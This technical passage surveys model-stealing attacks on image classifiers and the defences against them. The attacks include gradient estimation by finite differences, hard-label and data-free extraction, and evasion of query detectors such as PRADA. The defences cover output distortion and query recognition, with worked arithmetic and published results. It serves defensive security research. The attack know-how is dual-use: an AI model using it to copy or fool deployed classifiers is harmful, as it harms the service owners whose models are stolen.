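A finite difference of hard labels is zero unless the step crosses the boundary between two classes. When it does, the result is $1/h$ or $-1/h$, so its size depends on the attacker's chosen step size, not on how steeply the victim's output changes. At (0.8, 0.6), the attacker would have to darken the first pixel to 0.3 before the label changed from "cat" to "dog".

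The boundary contains information about the gradient. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018), which aims to fool classifiers, replaces the abrupt label with the distance from the image to the boundary in a chosen direction. This distance usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, so finite differences work again. In the toy case, the distance is 0.5 if the attacker only darkens the first pixel. If the attacker also brightens the second pixel by a tenth as much, the distance falls to 0.479, which shows that brightening the second pixel makes "dog" more likely.

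But measuring each distance takes many queries. The attacker searches for the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, using one query each time. Narrowing an interval of length 1 to 0.001 takes ten queries, and narrowing it to 0.000001 takes 20. The search has to be precise because the attacker then subtracts two distances and divides by a small step, which magnifies any error just as it does with probabilities.

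*Sign-OPT* (2019) uses fewer queries by determining only whether the boundary is nearer or farther in the new direction. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) first finds a point on the boundary by binary search, then takes random steps from there and records which side each one lands on. It reverses the directions of the steps that land on the far side, then averages all the directions to estimate the one in which the output changes fastest.

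Each such step reveals only one of two possible results. To record every entry of an unknown gradient with eight binary digits, an attacker needs at least eight of these answers per entry, or 1.2 million for a 224×224 colour image. Simple averaging needs more. For $m$ random directions from a point exactly on the boundary, and a large $d$, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

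$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+\pi d/2}}.$$

Reaching a cosine of 0.99 therefore takes about $77d$ queries, or 238,000 for a 32×32 colour image. With exact probabilities, 3,073 queries give the whole gradient, including its length. The disadvantage is smaller for rough estimates, where averaging signs alone takes only about 1.6 times as many random directions as averaging exact slopes to reach the same cosine. Much of the increase in queries then comes from finding the boundary.

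A hard-label estimate is also less useful to the attacker than a soft-label gradient. It describes the victim at a point on the boundary, which may be far from the real image, and it gives a direction but no length. A clone that uses gradients as training targets would have to learn from that boundary point instead of the real image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes methods that estimate gradients from hard labels as typically needing many queries and still struggling when the input has many dimensions. Zhao and colleagues did not test this case, since their "hard labels" came with a probability.

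### Smooth distortions

A service could return answers that are badly wrong and still leave finite differences intact. Suppose it replaces each probability $p$ of "cat" with

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2},$$

which makes the classifier look more confident. At (0.8, 0.6), the service returns 0.881 instead of 0.731, an error of 0.15. With a step of 0.01, the bounded-error theorem would allow an error of about 42 in the gradient. Yet the attacker measures approximately (0.420, −0.210), very close to the true (0.393, −0.197). Neighbouring pictures have almost the same error, so the subtraction removes most of it.

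The attacker has measured the gradient correctly, but for the distorted function. In this example, the distortion has the same effect as doubling the weights, from (2, −1) to (4, −2). A clone trained on these answers and gradients would learn the doubled weights and give overconfident probabilities. It would still name the same class as the victim for every picture, so the distortion would not hurt an attacker who only wanted the classifications.

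A smooth distortion does more harm when it changes quickly from one picture to the next. Suppose the service adds $0.001\sin(1000x_1)$ to the true probability. No answer is wrong by more than 0.001, but the slope for the first pixel can shift by as much as 1. At (0.8, 0.6), a very small step would give a slope of about −0.055 instead of 0.393, so even the sign would be wrong. Repeating the queries would give the same result. With a step of 0.1, the added term can shift the estimate by at most 0.02.

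## Defences that alter answers or inputs

A service can deliberately introduce errors by making its answers coarser, distorting them by a fixed rule, choosing a new distortion for every query, or randomly changing the picture or the network before computing the answer. All of these can make the model harder to copy, but they affect a finite difference very differently, and some hardly affect it at all.

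### Coarser answers

The simplest defence is to return only the highest probabilities. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) reported in *How to Steer Your Adversary* that the OpenAI API returned only the top 2% of its language models' probabilities, and AI21 Studio only the top 0.03%. An image classifier with 200 classes could likewise return only its top five.

Returning fewer class probabilities does little to prevent gradient estimation. The remaining probabilities are exact, so their finite differences are as accurate as before. For a 224×224 colour image, the usual 150,529 queries now give the gradients of five probabilities instead of 200.

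Rounding removes digits from the returned probabilities instead of removing classes, so it interferes with finite differences. Rounding to two decimals is coarse enough to hide the small changes needed to estimate a gradient pixel by pixel, but most customers would never notice it. It most affects customers interested in unlikely classes, because every probability below 0.005 becomes zero.

If the victim returns only the label, nearly every finite difference is zero, but ordinary copying still works. In *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*, Luan, Wang and colleagues (2025) copied a classifier of 200 bird species by sending it 23,000 general photographs. The clone reached 55.5% accuracy when the victim returned probabilities and 31.3% when it returned labels. With 10,000 queries to a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, the figures were 73.4% and 63.6%.

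If a service already returns only labels, the one way left to distort its answers is to make some labels wrong. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tests a defence that flips each prediction with a probability of 10%, on networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The paper's attack still outperformed the other attacks. The defence also makes the service much less accurate for honest customers, since a classifier that was right 95% of the time would be right only about 86% of the time.

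### Fixed distortions

A fixed distortion always turns the same probabilities into the same answer. The best-known example is the *reverse sigmoid*, which Lee, Edwards and colleagues proposed in 2018. For two classes, write $p$ for the true probability and $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the raw score behind it. The service returns

$$\hat p = p-\beta\left(\sigma(\gamma z)-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength and shape of the distortion. With $\beta$ = 0.7 and $\gamma$ = 0.2, a true probability of 0.953 comes back as 0.851, 0.982 as 0.849, and 0.993 as 0.832. Above about 0.968, the returned probability falls as the true one rises, so the same answer can stand for two different levels of confidence. The winning class stays the same.

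As with other smooth distortions, a finite difference correctly measures the slope of the distorted output. At (0.8, 0.6) in the two-pixel classifier, the attacker would get (0.324, −0.162), which is the true gradient multiplied by 0.82. For a picture with a true probability of 0.982, the factor would be −0.70, so the estimate would point in exactly the opposite direction to the true gradient.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guardian*, test an even simpler distortion. They add the same number $r$ to all $k$ class probabilities and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

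$$p_i''=\frac{p_i+r}{1+kr}.$$

With ten classes and $r$ = 0.5, the flattened probability is $(p_i+0.5)/6$. Every slope becomes exactly one sixth of its true value, so the direction of the input gradient is unchanged. Rounding does more damage after flattening because, although the curvature also shrinks sixfold, the possible rounding error relative to the gradient's length grows by a factor of $\sqrt6$, or about 2.4.

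Flattening alone cut DFME's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 53.5%. A clone that matched the flattened answers perfectly would predict the same classes as the victim, so the distortion must make training harder. One likely reason is that DFME reconstructs raw scores from logarithms of the probabilities. After flattening, two reconstructed scores can differ by at most $\ln 3$, about 1.1, however certain the victim is.

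An attacker who knew $r$ could reverse the flattening exactly. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) makes the same point about a different fixed function applied to a language model's scores, and therefore adds noise.

### Distortions aimed at the clone's weights

*Prediction poisoning*, by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, and *gradient redirection*, by Mazeika and colleagues, compute a new distortion for each query. Both are designed to disturb the parameter gradient, which the attacker uses to train the clone. They affect the input gradient, which the attacker estimates through queries, only as a side effect.

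In the two-pixel example, the clone with the weights (1, 1) gives 0.802 and the victim's true answer is 0.731, so training lowers both weights. If the victim returns 0.9 instead, the parameter gradient is

$$(0.802-0.9)\times(0.8,\,0.6)=(-0.078,\,-0.059),$$

so training raises both weights. For the first weight, this is towards the victim's value of 2, but for the second it is away from −1. The customer still gets the answer "cat".

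Prediction poisoning creates such an answer by mixing the true probabilities $f(x)$ with a misleading set $\eta$. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, write the result as

$$y'=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,\eta.$$

The service chooses $\eta$ to turn the parameter gradient as far as possible from its original direction. It cannot see the clone, so it computes this gradient on a stand-in network. In the example, mixing in complete certainty of "cat" with $\alpha$ = 0.63 gives the answer of 0.9. If the service mixes in the same $\eta$ for a neighbouring picture, the slopes shrink to 37% of their true size and the attacker measures (0.146, −0.073). This input gradient still points in the right direction, although the parameter gradient has reversed.

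Gradient redirection alters the returned probabilities to push the clone's parameter gradient towards a target that the defender picks, and limits the total change to a budget $\epsilon$. Mazeika and colleagues proved that a simple procedure finds the best change within this budget. The service computes how much a little extra probability in each class would push the gradient towards the target. It then adds $\epsilon/2$ to the most useful class and removes the same total from the least useful ones.

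Suppose the true probabilities are 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox". "Dog" is the most useful class and "fox" the least, and the budget is 0.2. The service adds 0.1 to "dog" and takes all 0.05 from "fox" and the remaining 0.05 from "cat". This gives 0.65 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0 for "fox".

If the order of usefulness is the same for a neighbouring picture, the service again adds 0.1 to "dog". Subtracting one answer from the other removes this constant, so the attacker measures the slope for "dog" exactly. The slope for "fox" disappears, and the slope for "cat" becomes the sum of the slopes for "cat" and "fox". If the order changes between the two pictures, a probability can jump by 0.1, which adds 10 to the measured slope when the step is 0.01. Gradient redirection should therefore leave many finite differences intact and ruin a few.

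An attacker can also ignore the probabilities and use only the winning class. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) says that the reverse sigmoid fails against this, and Luan and colleagues' results for birds show the same weakness in both per-query defences. Prediction poisoning and gradient redirection reduced the clone's accuracy from 55.5% to 24.9% and 24.3%. When the attacker trained on labels alone, the clone reached 30.7% and 31.2%, about the same as label-only training without any defence. *ADS-C* (2026), which applies a similar idea to classifiers without ever changing the winning class, says it aims only to remove the extra benefit of soft labels.

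### Wrong answers for unfamiliar pictures

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, *adaptive misinformation*, gives wrong answers only to suspicious queries. A query counts as suspicious if the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold, because attackers often lack pictures like those in the victim's training set, and classifiers tend to be less certain about unfamiliar pictures. The service answers other queries normally. For suspicious ones, it switches gradually to a second network, which the defender has trained to give low probability to the correct class.

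Well below the threshold, a finite difference accurately estimates the slope of the misleading network instead of the victim's. Near the threshold, the estimate also includes the change from one network to the other.

On a set of 17 kinds of flower, adaptive misinformation held the clone to 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning, while the protected classifier had about 91% in both cases. It has done much worse against data-free attacks. Yang and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10, with 20 million queries per attack. The table gives the clone's accuracy:

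| Defence | DFME | DFMS | DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 91.2% | 94.0% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 67.8% | 73.9% | 69.1% |
| Prediction poisoning | 70.5% | 75.7% | 69.6% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 82.0% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Flattening | 53.5% | 62.1% | 61.2% |

Adaptive misinformation lowered the clone's accuracy by only about six points. A generator may learn to make images that the victim classifies confidently enough to pass the defence's threshold.

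Most of the harm in the table seems to come from training the clone on distorted answers, rather than from spoiled gradient estimates. DFME estimates the victim's gradient, whereas DFMS and DisGUIDE do not, so DFME should have suffered far more than the other two if the defences worked mainly by spoiling those estimates. Each defence lowered all three by similar amounts. Prediction poisoning, for example, took 17.6 points from DFME, 15.5 from DFMS and 24.5 from DisGUIDE. The exact size of the drops is less certain, because the undefended 88.1% for DFME equals the figure that Truong and colleagues published, and Yang and colleagues may have copied it instead of running the attack again.

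### MeCo

One defence targets the finite difference directly. Wang, Shen and colleagues, in *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training*, introduced MeCo in 2023. It adds a small random pattern to every picture before the victim classifies it. A small network, the perturbation generator, takes the picture and some fresh random numbers and produces the pattern, so different pictures can get different amounts of noise. If $T$ is the victim, $r$ the perturbation generator and $\xi$ the random numbers, the service returns

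$$T\big(x+r(x,\xi)\big).$$

A finite difference compares two answers, and each now has its own random pattern, $v_1$ or $v_2$. For small patterns, the measured slope along a direction $u$ is approximately

$$u\cdot g+\frac{g\cdot(v_1-v_2)}{h}.$$

Adding noise to the picture also adds noise to the answer, and dividing by $h$ magnifies it. Suppose the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each pixel of the picture (0.8, 0.6). The probability of "cat" then varies by about 0.0044, which few customers would care about. But with a step of 0.01, the error in the slope is typically about 0.62, larger than the true slope of 0.393. With the step of 0.00001 that Zhao, Deng and colleagues use, the error is about 620.

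Wang and colleagues train the victim and the perturbation generator together, in repeated rounds:

1. They move each training picture a short way towards versions that the victim finds harder to classify. These stand in for unusual pictures from honest customers.
2. They add the random pattern to the harder pictures and have the victim classify them.
3. They adjust both networks to reduce the classification errors, plus a penalty for any change that the pattern makes to the probabilities of ordinary pictures.

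The first step matters to customers because leaving it out lowered the victim model's accuracy by more than five points. However, the training formula does not favour large patterns on an attacker's pictures, and a perturbation generator that added nothing would avoid the penalty altogether. The defence seems to rely on the generator learning to suppress its noise only for pictures like those it was trained on.

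Wang and colleagues tested MeCo on a victim with 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. The table shows the accuracy of clones with the ResNet-18 architecture:

| Attack | Victim returns | Queries | No defence | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 20 million | 87.4% | 51.7% |
| MAZE, CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 20 million | 45.2% | 21.9% |
| DFMS, CIFAR-10 | Labels | 8 million | 84.7% | 76.9% |
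| DFME, CIFAR-100 | Probabilities | 200 million | 58.7% | 29.6% |
| DFMS, CIFAR-100 | Labels | 10 million | 72.6% | 59.3% |

The effect also depended on the clone's architecture. For DFME on CIFAR-10, MeCo took 36 points from ResNet-18 but only 12.5 from DenseNet-121.

Under MeCo, DFME and MAZE, which estimate gradients, lost far more clone accuracy on CIFAR-10 than DFMS did. MeCo may have caused this by disrupting their gradient estimates, but it also gives the clone wrong training answers, and no experiment by Wang and colleagues separates the two effects. DFMS also received only labels, so the type of answer could explain some of the difference.

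Another of their results makes the gradient explanation harder to accept. As a baseline, they added random noise directly to the returned probabilities, and DFME's clone still reached 84.3%, only three points below the undefended result. The noise changed the probabilities by up to 1.0 in total, whereas MeCo changed those of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures by only 0.099 on average. With a step of 0.001 along one random direction and a gradient of length 1, the true change in the output is only about 0.00002, so the noise should have decided the sign of nearly every estimate. Truong and colleagues found that DFME learned almost nothing when they randomised the signs.

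These findings are hard to reconcile. The baseline may have added similar noise to neighbouring pictures, and the subtraction would then have removed much of it. Otherwise, DFME must depend less on accurate gradient signs than Truong and colleagues' experiment suggests.

Wang and colleagues also tested the defence against two attackers who knew about it. One added random patterns of its own, and its clone fell to 25.8%. The other used only labels and reached 41.2%, ten points less than with probabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute the second result to many of the generated pictures lying near a boundary between classes, where a small pattern can change the label. Neither attacker averaged the answers to repeated queries.

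### Successors to MeCo

The same team's *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents attack-aware training, a defence that randomises the network instead of the picture. The service slightly changes the victim's weights at random for each query, so the two answers in a finite difference come from slightly different networks. Training makes these changes as large as possible for simulated unfamiliar pictures and as small as possible for the victim's training data. Unlike MeCo's formula, this explicitly encourages large noise. Wang and colleagues report significantly less accurate clones against both soft-label and hard-label data-free attacks.

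Luan and colleagues' *Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (DNF) gives the victim model several exits where it can stop computing, each with a small classifier. The service returns the first answer whose highest probability exceeds that exit's threshold. On CIFAR-10, the thresholds rise from 0.90 to 0.96. Early answers are often wrong because the early layers have extracted little useful information.

Training uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For familiar pictures, training increases the information that the network's internal features carry about the correct class. For artificial unfamiliar pictures, it reduces this information and encourages confident answers at the early exits. In a test of the trained network, about 55% of attack queries left at the first exit, while more than half of ordinary pictures left at the third.

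After training, the rule for choosing an early exit involves no chance, although Luan and colleagues describe the exits as random. If two neighbouring pictures leave at the same exit, their finite difference correctly measures the slope of that exit's classifier. The answer jumps only when they leave at different exits. DNF must therefore protect the model mainly by giving misleading answers that the attacker cannot correct by repeating a query.

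Luan and colleagues tested the main defences against both a data-free attack and real photographs. All the clones in the table learned from probabilities:

| Defence | DFME on CIFAR-10, 20 million queries | Photographs sent to the bird classifier, 23,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 55.5% |
| Random noise in the answer | 84.3% | 39.8% |
| Prediction poisoning | 78.1% | 24.9% |
| Gradient redirection | 79.3% | 24.3% |
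| MeCo | 51.7% | 51.3% |
| DNF | 53.9% | 15.3% |

MeCo works well in the first column and hardly at all in the second, while prediction poisoning and gradient redirection show the opposite pattern. An attacker with real photographs needs no gradient estimates, so disrupting them has no effect, but distorting the parameter gradient interferes with the only training the attack uses. The defences' targets may not explain the whole pattern, because the datasets and numbers of queries also differ. Wang and colleagues had already found that MeCo weakens as the attacker's pictures become more like the training data, because it adds less noise to such pictures.

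DNF does well in both columns, although MeCo is slightly better against DFME on CIFAR-10. DNF has a clear lead on harder datasets. DFME's clone reached 18.0% on CIFAR-100 under DNF and 29.6% under MeCo. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 10.2% under DNF and 23.3% under MeCo. DNF was less effective against hard-label DFMS, whose clone still reached 76.5% on CIFAR-10.

MISLEADER, a 2025 defence by Cheng and colleagues, answers queries with a group of different networks distilled from the original. *Let Them Steal* (2026) says these networks answer inconsistently when extraction is suspected but stay accurate for ordinary queries. During training, the defender alters training pictures to simulate an attacker's queries and tries to make the answers less useful to a clone. Unlike adaptive misinformation, the method does not assume that an attacker's pictures look unfamiliar. Its effect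 on a finite difference depends on how the networks' answers are combined. An attacker can measure the slope of a fixed combination, but a combination that changes between queries adds noise.

A ranking of these defences means little without a description of the attacker. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) makes this argument about language models and calls for defenders to state the attacker's query budget, what data the attacker already has, and how the attacker uses the service. In its case study, the same defence could count as effective or ineffective depending on these assumptions.

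### Averaging the noise away

In principle, an attacker can average out the randomness in MeCo and in random weight changes by sending the same picture many times, because the service draws new random numbers for each query. This recovers the randomised victim's average answer, which may differ somewhat from the victim's answer without noise.

Estimating a full gradient through such noise takes a very large number of queries. MeCo's average total change of 0.099 on CIFAR-10 could move the winning class's probability by about 0.05. If each answer has random noise of that size, and the gradient length and curvature are the same illustrative values used for the rounding errors, reducing the error to half the gradient's length takes about 190,000 repeats of each query, even with the best step size. That is 580 million queries for one 32×32 colour image, whereas DFME's entire budget in these experiments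 was 20 million.

In a data-free attack, the noise would partly cancel over many pictures and training rounds, even without repeated queries. This may help explain why DFME still reached 51.7% against MeCo.

A service can make repeating an identical query useless by adding the same noise every time it receives the same input. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* applies this to a language model. The service feeds the model's last internal state and a secret key into a function whose output looks random, and uses that output to set the noise, so an attacker without the key cannot predict it.

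An attacker can still reduce the effect of fixed noise by averaging over slightly different pictures. These have different internal states and get unrelated noise, so the errors along many different directions tend to cancel. This takes about as many queries as averaging out fresh noise. However, a service that monitors its queries could notice large numbers of identical or nearly identical pictures and block the attacker long before the average became useful.

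### What honest users pay

Yang and colleagues measured the cost of the reverse sigmoid and adaptive misinformation on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% accuracy. Wang and colleagues, and later Luan and colleagues, measured the other defences on one with 94.9%:

| Defence | Accuracy lost, in points | Total change in the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse sigmoid | 3.7 | – |
| Adaptive misinformation | 0.9 | – |
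| Random noise in the answer | 0.9 | up to 1.0 |
| Prediction poisoning | 0.3 | up to 1.0 |
| Gradient redirection | 0.3 | up to 1.0 |
| MeCo | 0.7 | 0.1 on average |
| DNF | 0.6 | – |

The figure for the reverse sigmoid is surprising, because Kariyappa and Qureshi describe it as a defence that preserves accuracy. Yang and colleagues may have used a setting strong enough to change the ranking of the classes.

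Accuracy alone doesn't capture much of the harm to customers. A defence that changes the probabilities by a total of 1.0 across all classes can return a true probability of 0.95 as 0.45. This matters to a customer who sends every uncertain case to a human expert, though hardly to someone sorting holiday photographs. MeCo keeps the probabilities much closer to their true values, but a customer who submits the same picture twice can get two different answers.

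The older defences protect little when they make smaller changes to the answers. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests with real photographs, a clone trained on CIFAR-10 answers had an error rate of 8.7% when prediction poisoning could change the probabilities by 0.1 in total, and 9.5% when it could change them by 0.5. The clone's error reached 22.6% only when the service accepted five more percentage points of error in its own answers. *D-ADD* notes that any defence that distorts every answer has to keep the distortion weak, because honest customers receive it too.

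Adaptive misinformation was meant to avoid lowering the protected classifier's accuracy, and Kariyappa and Qureshi reported a loss of under half a percentage point. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports larger losses as the defender raises the threshold, with accuracy falling from 91.6% to 89.1%, and then to 85.1% at the strongest setting.

Some defences also make each answer take longer to compute. Prediction poisoning needs a separate gradient calculation for every class, while gradient redirection adds about as much work as three more runs of the stand-in network. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier defences for such delays in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*. In Wang and colleagues' tests, MeCo answered 17 to 172 times faster than prediction poisoning and gradient redirection. DNF roughly halves the computing time because many pictures leave the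 network early.

These measurements largely miss the harm to customers with unusual pictures, because researchers normally measure a service's accuracy on test pictures that closely resemble its training data. Adaptive misinformation, MeCo, attack-aware training and DNF all give their least reliable answers to pictures that do not resemble that data. Someone who photographs a rare bird in fog may get a deliberately wrong answer, even though the undefended classifier would have recognised the bird.

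## Defences that recognise the queries

A service can also examine the images each customer sends, without changing its answers. Measuring the gradient of a 224×224 colour image pixel by pixel requires sending the original and 150,528 copies, each with a single value changed very slightly, which hardly any honest customer would do.

The usual measure of how far apart two images are is the Euclidean distance. It squares the difference in each value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Moving one value by 0.00001 therefore puts a query 0.00001 away from the original. Two unrelated photographs of this size, if their values typically differ by 0.3, are much farther apart:

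$$\sqrt{150{,}528\times0.3^2}\approx116.$$

That is about 12 million times the distance between the original and its altered copy.

### How PRADA works

Zhao and colleagues cite the detector from *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) as the main threat to pixel-level estimation. It relies on the fact that the distances between random points in a box nearly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest customer's pictures to do roughly the same. An attacker who computes new pictures from old ones controls how far apart they are, so the distances tend to cluster around a few values.

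PRADA keeps separate records for each account and handles every new picture in five steps:

1. The victim classifies the picture, and PRADA looks up the account's stored pictures in the same predicted class.
2. PRADA finds the nearest of these and adds the distance to a list that covers the whole account.
3. If the distance is above a limit for that class, PRADA stores the new picture. The limit is roughly the average distance recorded for the stored pictures minus one standard deviation, so pictures very close to earlier ones usually take up no memory.
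4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside any that are over three standard deviations from the average and tests whether the rest follow a bell curve.
5. If the test score is below a threshold $\delta$, PRADA raises an alarm.

The score is the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

$$W=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\,x_{(i)}\big)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

where $x_{(i)}$ are the distances sorted from smallest to largest and $\bar x$ is their average. The fixed weights $a_i$ come from what a sorted sample from a bell curve would look like. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit the curve and lower when they do not.

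To choose $\delta$, the service runs PRADA on honest traffic and takes the highest threshold that causes no false alarms. After an alarm it can block the account or start returning wrong answers. Juuti and colleagues suggest returning the second or third most likely class, so that the attacker thinks a picture has crossed a class boundary when it has not.

### The original results

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign. On digits, with $\delta$ = 0.96, PRADA detected Jacobian-based augmentation after 120 queries, 20 queries after the attacker ran out of its 100 real digits and started sending computed ones. An attack that began with random noise went undetected for 5,560 queries, but it copied the model very slowly. Simulated honest customers, who each sent 6,000 pictures, caused no false alarms.

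PRADA did less well on traffic signs. With $\delta$ = 0.87 it again raised no false alarms, but it missed one of the four attacks, which used larger steps between pictures. With $\delta$ raised to 0.94, PRADA detected this attack after 440 queries, but it also raised many false alarms for a customer who sent 30 photographs of each sign in a row, as a camera on an approaching car would.

PRADA was a reasonable defence against the attacks of 2018, most of which generated new images from a few real ones. It has done badly against attackers who send ordinary photographs. *D-ADD* reports a test in which an attacker queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with images from CIFAR-100. At a threshold that accepted 95% of honest queries, PRADA also accepted 95.5% of the attacker's.

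### PRADA against gradient queries

Juuti and colleagues suspected early on that finite differences would be easy to detect, because attacks that use them to fool a classifier can take thousands of queries per picture. Zhao and colleagues tested this on model stealing, using one million pixel-level queries and one million that changed whole superpixels. The PRADA defence could detect all the pixel-level queries, but it caught only a few of the superpixel queries at the start and then none.

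Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by distance. A superpixel usually contains at least 900 pixels, and they argue that moving so many at once avoids the extremely small distances that give pixel-level queries away. But at their stated step of 0.00001, moving 900 values gives a distance of

$$\sqrt{900}\times0.00001=0.0003.$$

This is 30 times the single-pixel distance, yet still nearly 400,000 times smaller than the distance between the two unrelated photographs.

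The overall size of the distances also doesn't affect PRADA's test. If every distance were 30 times longer, the top and bottom of the formula for $W$ would both grow by a factor of 900 and the score would stay the same. This fits the original experiments, where PRADA caught Jacobian-based augmentation almost at once even though the distances it produces are not always tiny. A step of 0.1 on all 784 pixels of a digit can put the new picture 2.8 away from the old one.

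A more likely explanation is that superpixels differ in size. Single-pixel steps all have the same length, so their distances form one narrow spike. Steps over superpixels vary in length, and their distances may resemble a bell curve. The large distances that appear when the attacker moves to a new photograph would not help PRADA much. Zhao and colleagues report 137 queries per image for their usual method, so fewer than 1% of the distances would be large, and PRADA would discard them as outliers before the test. This explanation is inferred from the published step size and PRADA's formula, and would need to be confirmed by experiment.

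The formula also fails when all the distances are exactly equal, because $W$ is then zero divided by zero. Rounding errors usually prevent this, but a service should have a separate rule for identical distances, since they are the most obvious sign of pixel-by-pixel measurement.

PRADA also cannot raise an alarm until it has recorded more than 100 distances. By then, an attacker measuring single pixels has estimated less than 0.1% of the gradient for one 224×224 image, while an attacker using superpixels, at 137 queries per image, has estimated most of it. Even a detector that reliably recognised superpixel queries would have to act sooner than PRADA to protect the first image.

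Zhao and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a service can stop pixel-level estimation, but weak evidence that superpixel queries are hard to detect, because it involved only one detector, which does not check for small distances.

### Searching for near-copies

A near-duplicate search does look for small distances. It compares each new query with earlier ones and counts how many are closer than a fixed limit. The table shows what it would have to tell apart for 224×224 colour images:

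| Difference between the two pictures | Distance |
|---|---|
| None (an exact repeat) | 0 |
| One value moved by 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 900 values moved by 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| One value moved by 1/255 | 0.004 |
| 900 values moved by 1/255 | 0.12 |
| Every value changed by 1/255 | 1.5 |
| Unrelated photographs, 0.3 per value | 116 |

The table includes steps of 1/255 because queries with smaller steps would be exact repeats in 8-bit files. The row with a distance of 1.5 represents harmless changes, such as camera noise or resaving a photograph at slightly lower quality.

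A limit of 0.5 would flag every gradient step in the table but not the re-saved photograph. It would also flag exact repeats, which honest customers do send, for example when an app retries a failed upload. Counting the copies should distinguish most of these customers from attackers, because a customer might upload the same picture twice or ten times but would have little reason to send 137 slightly different versions of it, let alone 150,529.

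These distances follow from arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues did not test such a search. Still, the distances suggest that superpixel queries leave a signal that PRADA does not use. Larger steps would weaken the signal but increase the curvature error.

Searching for near-duplicate queries should also work against some data-free attacks. In DFME, two of every seven queries form a close pair, an image and its shifted copy, and in MAZE 11 of every 16 belong to a group of near-copies. DFMS and Dual Student send no shifted copies, so the search would find little unless the generator happens to produce near-duplicates.

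Published detectors of this type often compare pictures by using an encoder, a network that turns similar pictures into similar lists of numbers, rather than by comparing pixels. SEAT, a detector from 2021, looks for accounts that send several similar pictures. An encoder can match pictures even after visible changes such as a shift in colour, but it is also more likely than a pixel comparison to match successive frames of an honest customer's video. The steps used by Zhao and colleagues are so small that an encoder is unnecessary.

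### Recognising unusual pictures

Another approach ignores the distances between queries and asks, as adaptive misinformation does, whether the pictures resemble the victim's training data.

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares the victim's internal response to a query with its responses to typical training pictures. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it uses 100 pictures from each class that the victim classifies confidently. When a query arrives, the detector records the victim's features at five layers, meaning the numbers those layers compute on the way to an answer. It then measures how far these are from the features of the 100 pictures in the predicted class. A small trained network uses the resulting 500 distances to judge whether the query is suspicious. Since one picture is weak evidence, the detector averages the network's output over a batch of queries from the same account.

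Yao and colleagues compared FDINet with PRADA and SEAT on four classifiers, for objects, traffic signs, faces and skin cancer. The table gives the range of detection rates across the four, with batches of 500 queries:

| Attacker's pictures | PRADA | SEAT | FDINet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures altered by Jacobian-based augmentation | 97–100% | 69–91% | 88–95% |
| Photographs from another source (two attacks) | 0–39% | 0–65% | 80–100% |
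| Generated pictures (DFME) | 1–30% | 75–89% | 100% |

With 50 queries, FDINet still detected at least 99.8% of the DFME batches, while SEAT detected between 4.5% and 34% and PRADA detected none. DFME's shifted copies may partly explain SEAT's success at 500 queries.

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) saves copies of the victim network at 5 or 11 points during its training and has all of them classify each query. A picture is easy if its label settles in the early copies, and hard if its label changes until late in training. Pictures unlike the training data are rarely easy, so HODA counts how many pictures of each difficulty an account has sent and compares the counts with the usual pattern.

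With 11 saved networks and 100 queries per account, HODA detected every simulated attacker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including those who sent only photographs from other datasets. It falsely flagged about 0.02% of honest accounts. On CIFAR-10, PRADA detected only 4.4% of the attackers who sent CIFAR-100 photographs, even after 500 queries. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues mainly studied attacks that use altered or borrowed pictures, so their results are weaker evidence about data-free attacks.

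*SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checks each picture separately and keeps no history. It uses a network trained to rebuild the victim's training pictures after parts have been hidden. This network makes larger errors on unfamiliar pictures. A second classifier, trained on rebuilt pictures, labels the rebuilt query. The query is more suspicious if this label differs from the victim's.

This worked much better on generated pictures than on slightly altered real ones. Detectors are commonly measured by the chance that they score a random attack query higher than a random honest one, where 50% means guessing. With 10,000 attack queries on CIFAR-10, SAME reached 98% against DFME, which generates its pictures, but only 81% against Jacobian-based augmentation, which alters real ones. At a threshold that caught 95% of DFME's pictures, SAME also flagged 8% of honest ones. Catching 95% of the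 altered real pictures raised that false-alarm rate to 58%, far too high for a paid service.

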